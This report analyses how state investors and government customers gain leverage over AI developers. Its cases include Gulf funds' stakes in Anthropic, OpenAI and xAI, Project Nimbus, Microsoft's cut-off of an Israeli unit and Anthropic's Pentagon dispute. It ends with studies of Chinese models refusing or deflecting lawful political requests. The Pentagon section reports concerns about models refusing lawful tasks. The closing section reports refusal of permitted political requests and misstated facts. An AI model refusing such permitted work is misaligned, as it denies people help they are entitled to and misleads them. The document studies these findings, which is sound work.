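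Amodei wanted any Gulf investment to be "purely financial", so that it gave investors no leverage. But according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, he acknowledged that "the implicit promise of investing in future rounds" could give them some soft power and make later requests harder to resist. He also worried that Anthropic might struggle to raise the largest sums without accepting other conditions. He planned to see how much it could raise without them, and to refuse if investors asked for any.

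Chief executives rarely describe this problem so plainly, and Amodei had little to gain from exaggerating it. But he wrote the memo before the new money arrived and was predicting what might happen, so it isn't evidence that any fund asked for a concession.

State funds then took part in each of Anthropic's large private rounds. The list of participants below comes mainly from Zawya, Institutional Investor and Anthropic's announcement of the May round, posted on the website of GIC (2026), one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds. QIA is the Qatar Investment Authority, MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment company, and Temasek belongs to Singapore's government.

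| Date | Money raised | Valuation | State investors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, MGX, QIA |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | GIC, MGX, QIA, Temasek |

MGX bought more shares when Anthropic listed in November. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026) reports that a spokesperson put MGX's unrealised gain at about $20 billion at the first day's closing price. The Associated Press valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion that day, so MGX must have owned at least 1.1% of it. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) criticised Anthropic for having Abu Dhabi as a part-owner while campaigning against authoritarian AI. The criticism raises a fair question about consistency, but a small stake in Anthropic carries almost no formal power.

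According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), ordinary investors hold Class A shares, while strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, separately elects a majority of the board.

Suppose a fund owns 2% of Anthropic in Class A shares. Amazon and Google own about 28% of the company without general votes (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so the fund would have about 3% of the Class A votes. Class A shares together have 49.9% of the general vote, so the fund would have about 1.5% of that vote. The founders can win any majority vote without the fund, and that vote fills only three of the seven board seats, so a voting stake of this size is worth little more than a non-voting one.

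Amazon and Google are large shareholders in Anthropic without general votes, but they still matter to it because they also supply it with computing capacity. Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over when it can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Google bought about $10 billion of shares at the listing, after which Anthropic could still request up to $10 billion of conditional financing. AMD, a chip maker, may buy another $2.5 billion of shares as its chips reach delivery and deployment milestones. Zinner notes that a supplier's having such rights doesn't show that it has used them to press Anthropic. A state fund could negotiate similar conditions for a future investment while its shares remained passive.

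Anthropic needs Gulf money far less than it did when Amodei wrote the memo. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing and expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Together, these sums are about three and a half times the $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year after September 2026. But Anthropic's commitments total about $900 billion, so it may well need to raise more later.

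The listing also ended Anthropic's ability to choose its shareholders. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) can now buy Class A shares on Nasdaq. But Anthropic would receive no money, because the fund would be buying from other investors, so the purchase would create little of the soft power that Amodei described.

### OpenAI and xAI

MGX has invested in Anthropic's two main American rivals as well. Abu Dhabi launched MGX in 2024 with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, and Sheikh Tahnoun chairs both G42 and MGX. In March 2026, MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, which was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in the company. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, so the filing didn't publicly disclose its shareholders. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board, so ordinary shareholder votes bring little control, as at Anthropic.

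Abu Dhabi has other ties to OpenAI. MGX is a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, and G42 is building a large Stargate site in Abu Dhabi. If OpenAI comes to rely on that site, a dispute over it could affect the company more than anything MGX does with its shares.

MGX and QIA both joined a $20 billion funding round for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in January 2026. Humain, the Saudi state-owned company, invested $3 billion in xAI. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February, and Humain's stake was due to become SpaceX shares (杨, *SpaceX IPO遭中东资本疯抢*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). SpaceX listed in June at a value of about $1.78 trillion. Even if Humain's stake had doubled in value by then, it would have been about a third of 1% of the company. Musk controls more than 82% of the votes (AFP, *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'*, 2026).

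Gulf investors appear to have played a smaller role in the SpaceX share sale than Asharq Al-Awsat's *Gulf Investors Shape Wall Street’s Biggest-Ever IPO* (2026) suggested by calling them its "backbone". PIF and Kuwait's fund each reportedly ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion of shares in the $75 billion sale, and may have received less. QIA was also considering a large order, but at least one other investor reportedly asked for more than $10 billion.

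Humain's other dealings with xAI deserve more attention than its shareholding. In November 2025, the two companies announced plans to build a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia and to deploy xAI's model, Grok, across the kingdom. Humain is therefore an investor, a supplier and a route to Saudi customers. If Saudi officials disliked what Grok said about the royal family, Humain could raise the matter as a business partner without using its shareholder votes.

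MGX's stakes in three rival AI developers are some evidence that it mainly wants a return, since an investor seeking control would probably concentrate its money. It also answers to outside investors. Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) reports that MGX closed a $49 billion fund with money from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. But holding all three stakes also strengthens MGX's bargaining position, because if one developer refuses a request, MGX can put more of its next investment into another.

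### Endeavor returns $400 million

In 2018, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund invested $400 million in Endeavor, a Hollywood talent and entertainment company, for a stake of less than 10%. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi that October, Endeavor decided to return the money, and it had done so by March 2019.

The sum was about 11% of Endeavor's 2018 revenue of roughly $3.6 billion. This was a large amount, but Endeavor had to find it only once, and it had other large investors. Ending a relationship with a customer that provided 11% of its revenue would have cost Endeavor those sales every year until it replaced them. Endeavor also had commercial reasons to act, because its business depended on actors and writers who might object to a Saudi shareholder.

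Endeavor did business with Saudi Arabia again after the refund. In 2023, it took control of the wrestling company WWE, which already had a long contract to stage events in the kingdom. A company may attract less criticism for selling to a government than for having it as a shareholder, even though the sales can give the company a stronger reason to please that government.

### Lucid's owner becomes its customer

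Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) agreed in 2018 to invest more than $1 billion in Lucid, a Californian maker of electric cars, and came to own about 60% of the company. In April 2022, the Saudi government agreed to buy 50,000 of Lucid's cars over ten years, with an option to buy another 50,000.

Lucid could have survived more easily without Saudi car orders than without Saudi financing. At its 2024 average revenue of about $79,000 per car delivered, 5,000 Saudi orders a year would bring in about $400 million. That is half of its 2024 revenue of $808 million, enough to make the Saudi government a dominant customer. But Lucid lost $2.7 billion that year, and between March and August a PIF affiliate committed $2.5 billion in new financing, about six times the annual value of the orders.

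A government also gains less from forcing down a supplier's price when it owns part of the supplier. Suppose the Saudi government made Lucid take $1,000 off each of the 50,000 cars. It would save $50 million, but PIF would bear 60% of Lucid's loss, or $30 million, so the state would be only $20 million better off. A customer with no stake in Lucid would keep the whole $50 million. This is why Klein and colleagues saw common ownership as a cure for hold-up.

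Share ownership does less to restrain a state's demands when they serve a political aim. If Saudi Arabia wanted a domestic factory that raised Lucid's costs by $100 million, it would get all of the political benefit while other shareholders bore $40 million of the cost. Lucid did open a Saudi factory in 2023, which may have been good business, since the company had announced government financing and incentives worth up to $3.4 billion over 15 years. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Lucid would have built there with a different owner.

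PIF's affiliate can also nominate five of Lucid's nine directors. If managers refused a request, the board could replace them, so the affiliate doesn't need to threaten to leave. American company law gives the other shareholders some protection, because a controlling shareholder owes them duties that an ordinary customer doesn't. They could sue over a contract that enriched the Saudi government at Lucid's expense, but they would have a weaker case against a concession that was profitable for Lucid and harmed only the public.

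If an AI company had such an owner, a ministry might never have to ask for a version without a safety filter, because the directors could change the policy for every customer and present it as a product decision. No Gulf fund is known to have close to this much control over Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX.

### Research on how state funds behave

The best-known study of sovereign wealth funds' investments is *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount*, by Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson (2015). It covers 1,018 purchases of shares in listed companies between 1980 and 2012. Share prices rose when a sovereign wealth fund invested, but by less than when a comparable private investor did. This discount was larger when funds took board seats, and when funds under strict government control bought bigger stakes. The companies' return on assets and sales growth declined over the next three years.

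Bortolotti and colleagues interpret this as evidence that political influence harms companies. The finding also gives some support to developers that accept only passive money, because the discount grew with the formal rights that passive terms remove. But a lower share price measures what investors expect, and the study doesn't record what funds asked managers to do. Investors may instead have expected state funds to be poor at supervising managers.

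*Friends or Foes?* (Kotter and Lel, 2011) found that sovereign wealth funds resembled passive institutional investors and had no substantial long-run effect on companies' performance or governance. *Firm Values and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (Dewenter, Han and Malatesta, 2010) looked instead for particular events, and at slightly more than half of the companies studied, it found at least one sign that the fund had monitored or influenced the business. Both results can be true, since a fund could help a company win a contract or object to one decision without changing its average profits.

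Who runs a fund also seems to affect how it invests. *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) found that funds with politicians involved in their management were more likely to invest at home and tended to buy into industries whose valuations later fell. MGX's chair is a national security adviser, but the fund invests heavily abroad and has made large gains, so it doesn't fit this pattern well.

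Newer research on Norway's sovereign wealth fund is the strongest evidence that a small shareholder can change companies without controlling them. The fund typically owns only 1% or 2% of a company. In 2012, it published a note on how it expected companies to govern themselves. *The Systemic Governance Influence of Expectation Documents* (Aguilera, Bermejo and colleagues, 2021) found that companies in its portfolio then moved towards those expectations. The fund votes its shares, so it isn't strictly passive, but votes of that size rarely decide anything. Its requests were public and mostly welcome to other shareholders. A private request to drop a safety rule would be harder for researchers to find, and managers might resist it more.

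A passive investor can therefore still gain some influence. Passive terms remove the rights most closely linked to political interference, and a company with plenty of cash can ignore a small shareholder that has nothing else to offer. But these terms protect a company much less if it expects to need the same fund again within a year, or if the fund's government also controls its data centres and customers. None of this research measured AI safety policies or model refusals. Nearly all of it concerns listed companies, whereas Gulf funds bought most of their AI stakes while the developers were private and raising money every few months.

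## Contracts and refusals: Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic

A supplier's freedom to refuse a government depends partly on the contracts it has already signed. Google and Amazon reportedly promised Israel that they would not suspend its cloud services even if Israel broke their rules. Microsoft kept its standard terms and used them in 2025 to stop selling some services to an Israeli military unit. In 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the Pentagon could use its models, and the US government tried to bar it from far more business than the Pentagon had given it. None of these contracts seems to have been worth more than about 1% of the supplier's revenue, so they are weak evidence about dominant customers, but better evidence about what happens when a state asks a supplier to give up its right to refuse.

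### Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military. In 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published an investigation based on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. According to the investigation, which The Wire republished, the contract forbids the companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if Israel breaches their terms of service or the companies later change their policies. A company that suspended service would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties.

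Israeli officials wanted the ban because they feared that foreign courts, employees or shareholders would push the companies to leave. Google and Amazon reportedly limited their own options in the way Schelling described, but they did so against their own staff and shareholders, and their customer benefited. Managers facing a protest over Nimbus could truthfully answer that suspending the service would be an expensive breach of contract.

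Israeli government documents support part of this account. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* cites a 63-page overview of the contract from the government's procurement website. According to the overview, only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply to the cloud services. Another document rules out any restrictions, including rules on permitted use, in the marketplace for other companies' software that Google hosts for Israeli agencies. Google's standard terms forbid uses that violate people's legal rights or can cause death or serious harm. The Finance Ministry refused to release the adjusted terms, so outsiders can't tell how far they differ from the standard ones.

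Google had repeatedly told journalists that the Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, gave employees a similar assurance. After the 2025 investigation, Google declined to comment on which Israeli demands it had accepted, but said that nothing had changed and that the reporters were falsely implying otherwise. Amazon replied that it doesn't discuss customers without their consent. Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that Israel makes companies break the law was baseless, but confirmed that Google and Amazon have "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests".

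Google and Amazon could settle the matter by publishing the contract's terms, but neither has. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wrote to both companies in late 2024 about the contract's human rights risks. According to EFF's *Google and Amazon* (2026), Amazon ignored the letters, and Google kept promising a reply but had given no meaningful answer more than a year and a half later.

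### Payments that carry a message

The leaked documents also describe an unusual duty to disclose. A court can order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. Israel reportedly wanted to know anyway, so the contract requires the company to send it a small payment within 24 hours of handing over the data. The amount in shekels is the dialling code of the country that received the data, followed by enough zeros to make four digits. The company would pay 3,900 shekels for Italy (+39) and 1,000 shekels, or about $300, for the United States or Canada (both +1). If the company believed the court's order prohibited even this signal, it would pay 100,000 shekels, and Israel would still learn that somebody had obtained its data.

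Former American prosecutors and other lawyers told the Guardian that such payments could violate a company's duty to keep a court order secret. Several experts thought the scheme might comply with the letter of the law but defeat its purpose. Israeli officials also noted that a company might face a choice of "violating the contract or violating their legal obligations".

Amazon said it has no process for getting around its confidentiality obligations, and Google called the idea that it would evade its legal duties "categorically wrong". Neither answered when reporters asked whether it had ever used the code, and there is no public evidence of a payment. If the documents are accurate, though, a foreign state got two of the world's largest companies to promise it information that their home government might forbid them to share. Under this clause, a company would also hide that disclosure from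 the court.

### Why Google and Amazon accepted

Neither company needed the money. The contract runs for an initial seven years, and if the two companies share it equally, each gets about $86 million a year. That is roughly 0.03% of the 2021 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company (about $258 billion), and 0.02% of Amazon's (about $470 billion).

In a December 2020 email that The Intercept obtained, written before Google won the contract, company lawyer Edward du Boulay warned executives that they would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". Israel would be able to change the contract on its own, and Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages if Israel broke the rules on permitted uses. But du Boulay also wrote that the business side believed Nimbus was the world's largest government purchase of public cloud services at the time,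 and he mentioned its "strategic nature". Google may have hoped that winning the contract would help it sell cloud services to other governments, and a customer's share of current revenue doesn't include such potential sales.

Israel also had other bidders. Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept the conditions. The same kind of selection complicates the studies of American contractors. Israel could set the terms while several companies still wanted the work, so it did not need to make Google or Amazon dependent on it.

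Leaving now would be harder for either company than refusing would have been in 2021. Both have built large data centres in Israel and would have to find other customers for these as well as pay the penalties.

### Microsoft switches off part of an account

Microsoft's work for the Israeli military falls under separate contracts. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian and its partners reported that a military surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was storing a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In a statement updated on 15 August, Microsoft (2025) said its standard terms prohibit storing data from broad or mass surveillance of civilians. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with technical help from an independent consultancy.

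This was Microsoft's second review of its Israeli business that year. In the original version of the same statement, published in May, the company said it had found no evidence that the defence ministry had broken its terms, but cautioned that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

Microsoft promises its customers privacy, so the second review had to establish what Unit 8200 was storing without opening the unit's files. The company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that investigators examined Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. The investigators found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

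Records like these can show how much data a customer stores and where, but not whether the files are recordings of phone calls. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information that Microsoft couldn't get. The journalists had also told the investigators which unit, country and type of data to look for.

On 25 September, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. It could end these services selectively because they ran on its own machines under subscriptions it could cancel one by one. Its cybersecurity work for Israel continued, and an organiser of No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, told The Verge that the vast majority of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military remained intact. The group had recently held a sit-in at Smith's office. The press reports, the employees' protest and the review all came within two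 months, so it is hard to know how much each contributed to the decision.

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, before the decision, according to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions about this. If the transfer went ahead, the recordings moved from Microsoft, which could suspend the service, to Amazon, which had reportedly promised not to do so.

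Microsoft's refusal therefore ended some of its own involvement but probably didn't end the surveillance. The company has reported no penalty or loss from the decision. It doesn't publish its revenue from the Israeli military, but even a contract as large as the entire Nimbus contract, paid in a single year, would have been about 0.4% of Microsoft's $282 billion annual revenue.

### Anthropic keeps two limits

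The most detailed account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That averages at most $100 million a year, about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026. Anthropic also supplied the Pentagon through other contractors, so its total defence income was higher.

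Anthropic had already relaxed its rules for the Pentagon. The relaxed policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The government raised no security concerns about these limits, and gave Anthropic a top secret clearance with them in place after an 18-month review.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that current law didn't account for how much AI would expand surveillance. The Pentagon's main contract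 supplied less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, but the Pentagon had still won considerable changes to Anthropic's use policy before the company refused anything.

Anthropic couldn't have enforced the two limits itself. It couldn't see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government version recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores. The limits were promises by the customer, and Anthropic would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it.

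Even asking how a customer had used its model could cause trouble for an AI company. According to a Pentagon official, an Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the official identified no attempt to stop it, but the Pentagon cited the question in its case against Anthropic. An AI company that can't detect violations itself has to ask such questions to find out whether a customer is keeping its promises.

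On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's wording. He told its representatives that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

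### Powers of a buyer and powers of a government

Any large customer could have done some of this. A bank that wanted a model without limits could set a deadline, sign with a rival and tell the press that its old supplier was arrogant. It could also bar its contractors from using that supplier's model in their work for the bank. Nobody in the court case disputed that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI company.

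A bank can't officially declare its supplier a threat to national security or threaten to compel it to deliver. It also has no ordinary way to stop its contractors from buying the supplier's products for work unrelated to the bank. Lin treated the government's measures as an exercise of sovereign power because they went far beyond ending or refusing a contract.

The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the agreement's maximum annual value and about a seventh of the annual revenue rate Anthropic had announced in February. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about working with it. Many companies need to stay on good terms with the US government, so the government could frighten Anthropic's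 other customers too.

A foreign government can penalise an American developer only where its own law applies. But where the state owns the largest banks, telephone companies and energy firms, the penalty may cover most of the local market. If a Gulf government told all those companies to stop using a model, the effect within the country would resemble Hegseth's boycott. The developer's customers in Europe could ignore the order unless they also did business in the Gulf. A home government has more control, since it can also restrict which foreigners may use the developer's models.

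Defenders of the Pentagon argue that it had a real operational problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes for the America First Policy Institute that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vital supplier creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. An officer planning an operation would reasonably want to know whether the software will work. A model might also refuse part of a task because of its training, even if its developer no longer has access to it, and testing before deployment might not reveal every such refusal. These risks are a good reason to test the model thoroughly or buy a different one, but a much weaker reason to stop an aircraft maker from using Claude in its accounts department.

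### Two courts and two rulings

Hegseth applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Later that month, Lin suspended the government-wide ban, the boycott and the label under one of the laws. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label under the other. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. MeriTalk reported that, as a result, Anthropic couldn't get Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything except Pentagon work.

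Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticising it. The private negotiations had stayed polite. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally approved the label, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". Lin thought it plausible that the government would have quietly made a deal after punishing Anthropic in public.

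If Lin is right, Anthropic suffered mainly for publicising the disagreement, and a supplier in a similar dispute would have a reason to keep its customer's demands secret. But publicity can also help a company hold its position, as Schelling argued. Anthropic had said publicly that it "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms, so a later retreat would have damaged its standing with its staff and other customers.

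The appeals court in Washington disagreed with her about the government's motive. On 25 September, it upheld the other label by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably treat Anthropic as a risk after the company refused to allow the two uses. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

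On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

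In late 2026, the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocked the government-wide ban and the boycott of unrelated business. This roughly matches the line between a buyer's powers and a government's, except that the surviving label legally marks Anthropic as a security risk, which a private customer could not do.

Contractors may also avoid Anthropic more than the law requires. In Lin's court, government lawyers conceded that the label at issue there wouldn't stop contractors from using Claude outside Pentagon work, or even as a general tool to write software for some Pentagon systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But after the September ruling on the other label, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely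 (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). A contractor that stopped entirely would be doing more than the Pentagon had asked, which is anticipatory compliance by a company outside the dispute.

Anthropic's losses from refusing are hard to estimate. Reuters reports that the company put its lost business in the billions, but it also grew quickly through 2026 and completed a record share sale in November. Lin gave little weight to the growth, because her order had suspended the harshest measures since March. Nobody knows how many customers would have left if the boycott had continued.

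### OpenAI takes the contract

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to OpenAI, the agreement lets the Pentagon use the company's models for all lawful purposes but rules out using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. After criticism, it added more explicit wording on surveillance of Americans. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety measures as "safety theater" in a message to employees that later leaked.

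If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI much like those it had punished Anthropic for keeping. But OpenAI tied its limits closely to existing law and Pentagon policy, while Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more. OpenAI's arrangement may make violations easier to detect, because a company that runs a model in the cloud with its own filters can notice forbidden requests that Anthropic would never have seen. Outsiders can't check how well the filters work on secret systems, or whether OpenAI would end the service if it found a breach.

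The replacement weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, since its refusal could no longer deprive the Pentagon of a capable model for long. Still, Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the government allowed six months to phase it out. In April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it around the same time. The US government seems to have wanted Anthropic's best products even while defending the label in court, so Anthropic had more leverage than the size of its contract would suggest.

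### Does a small share make refusal possible?

Having little revenue to lose does not seem to explain why Microsoft and Anthropic could refuse, because Google and Amazon had even less at stake in the Nimbus contract and still signed it.

| | Google and Amazon, Israel | Microsoft, Israeli military unit | Anthropic, Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | Under 0.1% each | Not published, probably under 1% | About 0.7% for the main contract |
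| Right to refuse | Reportedly signed away | Kept in standard terms | Two limits kept in the use policy |
| Detection | Amazon says it can't see customers' workloads | Press reports, then Microsoft's business records | No view of use after deployment |
| Cost of refusing | Lawsuit and penalties, so far untested | No known penalty | Pentagon work, and possibly billions in other sales |
| Replacement | None, as service continues | Unit reportedly planned to move to Amazon | OpenAI |

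Getting only a small share of its revenue from a government clearly isn't enough to make a supplier keep its right to refuse. These cases can't show whether a small share is necessary, because none involves a supplier that relied on the state for most of its revenue. Revenue share would look unimportant if such a supplier had also refused, and would look like a stronger explanation if it had given in, though one more case would hardly settle the question.

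Anthropic's refusal also came after Hegseth had threatened to cut it off from everyone affiliated with the Pentagon, so the company was risking many times the value of the agreement. But it had raised $30 billion from investors that month and could survive a bad year. A smaller developer with the same convictions and little cash might have accepted the Pentagon's terms, even if it got just as small a share of its revenue from the Pentagon.

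The timing of the demand probably explains more of the difference between Nimbus and the other two cases. Israel set its conditions before it chose a supplier, when each bidder knew that a rival might accept them. Microsoft already had a contract and standard terms that it could enforce. Anthropic had worked under its own limits for two years, and the Pentagon valued its product. A company has its best chance of securing the right to refuse a state's later demands before it signs a contract, but it may lose the contract if it insists on that right.

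The companies' values and staff may matter too. Anthropic told the court that dropping the two limits would contradict its founding purpose. Google has published principles on the use of AI and faced repeated employee protests, but it still bid for Nimbus on Israel's terms. There are too few companies to separate the effect of a company's convictions from that of its contract.

Nimbus should provide a better test when its first seven years end, around 2028. Google and Amazon will have less reason to accept a ban on suspending service if they no longer need the contract to attract other governments, but their data centres in Israel will be worth less without the state's business. If both ask for their standard terms and Israel agrees, they probably accepted the original ban to win the tender. If they accept it again even though the contract still provides only a tiny share of their revenue,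 their investments since 2021 may be influencing them more than the revenue does.

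## Tests of what models refuse to say under government influence

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, will help a user organise a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the Canadian city names were replaced with Chinese ones, Kimi declined and pointed the user towards official channels. Tests like this can reveal political restrictions that a company has never announced. They are much weaker evidence about who wanted them, and none so far measures the effect of a customer's money.

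Researchers usually send the same sensitive questions to several models, or to a local and a global version of one model, often in more than one language. They count refusals, and some also look for answers that omit or misstate key facts. A model's overall refusal rate is weak evidence of government influence by itself, because a cautious developer's model may refuse sensitive questions about every country.

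### Chinese models

Liu and colleagues wrote 72 political requests, each in three versions set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, for a total of 216. All concerned lawful, non-violent activity. The table shows how often ten models explicitly refused them in English.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
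| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

General caution can't explain the 62-point gap for the Chinese models, since the requests were otherwise identical. These models refused 60% of requests to organise other people, compared with 33% of requests only to express an opinion. This difference held even for requests that supported the government, which fits earlier research on Chinese censors' fear of collective action.

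Simply comparing Chinese and American models gives a much less reliable result. Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models were especially likely to refuse political requests, compared with other harmful requests. They found an 18-point difference, but it could easily have arisen by chance, and it disappeared when they left out two American models.

The language of the test matters too. When requests were written in Chinese, the gap in explicit refusals between those about China and those about a foreign country shrank to about 20 points. But the Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. An audit that counted only refusals would have recorded many of these deflections as help.

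*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 3% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

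Pan and Xu found that models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and non-Chinese models. This suggests that training on censored text might contribute to the Chinese models' refusals but isn't the whole explanation, since the language of the question should then matter a great deal. The gap between the two groups also narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or different commercial goals probably don't explain it either.

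ChatGLM refused least often of the four Chinese models. The tested version came out before August 2023, when China began requiring developers to restrict political content, which suggests that regulation may have increased refusals in the other models. But ChatGLM also had academic origins, which may have made its developers less strict. Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important cause but that their study can't prove it.

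Chinese companies' models don't all refuse the same prompts, even though the companies are subject to the same law. *R1dacted* (2025) tested QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, on 10,030 prompts that trigger censorship in DeepSeek's R1, and it clearly refused only 13. One possible reason is that some companies restrict the model itself while others filter prompts on their servers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that another Alibaba model, Qwen3 Max, returned error messages for sensitive prompts, which suggests that a filter on the company's servers stopped them before they reached the model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that Moonshot's servers blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before its Kimi K3 model could answer.

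A researcher who downloads a model and runs it privately would not detect such a filter. The company could also add a restriction at a government customer's request without changing the model, and remove it just as easily when the contract ended.

### Arabic models built in the Gulf

There is less evidence on models from the Gulf, and much of it comes from institutions that build them. Refusal rates in Arabic are also hard to interpret. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures and found that Mistral, a French model, and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek all refused most often in Arabic. Some of the refusals it counted were responses stating that the model had no information about the person.

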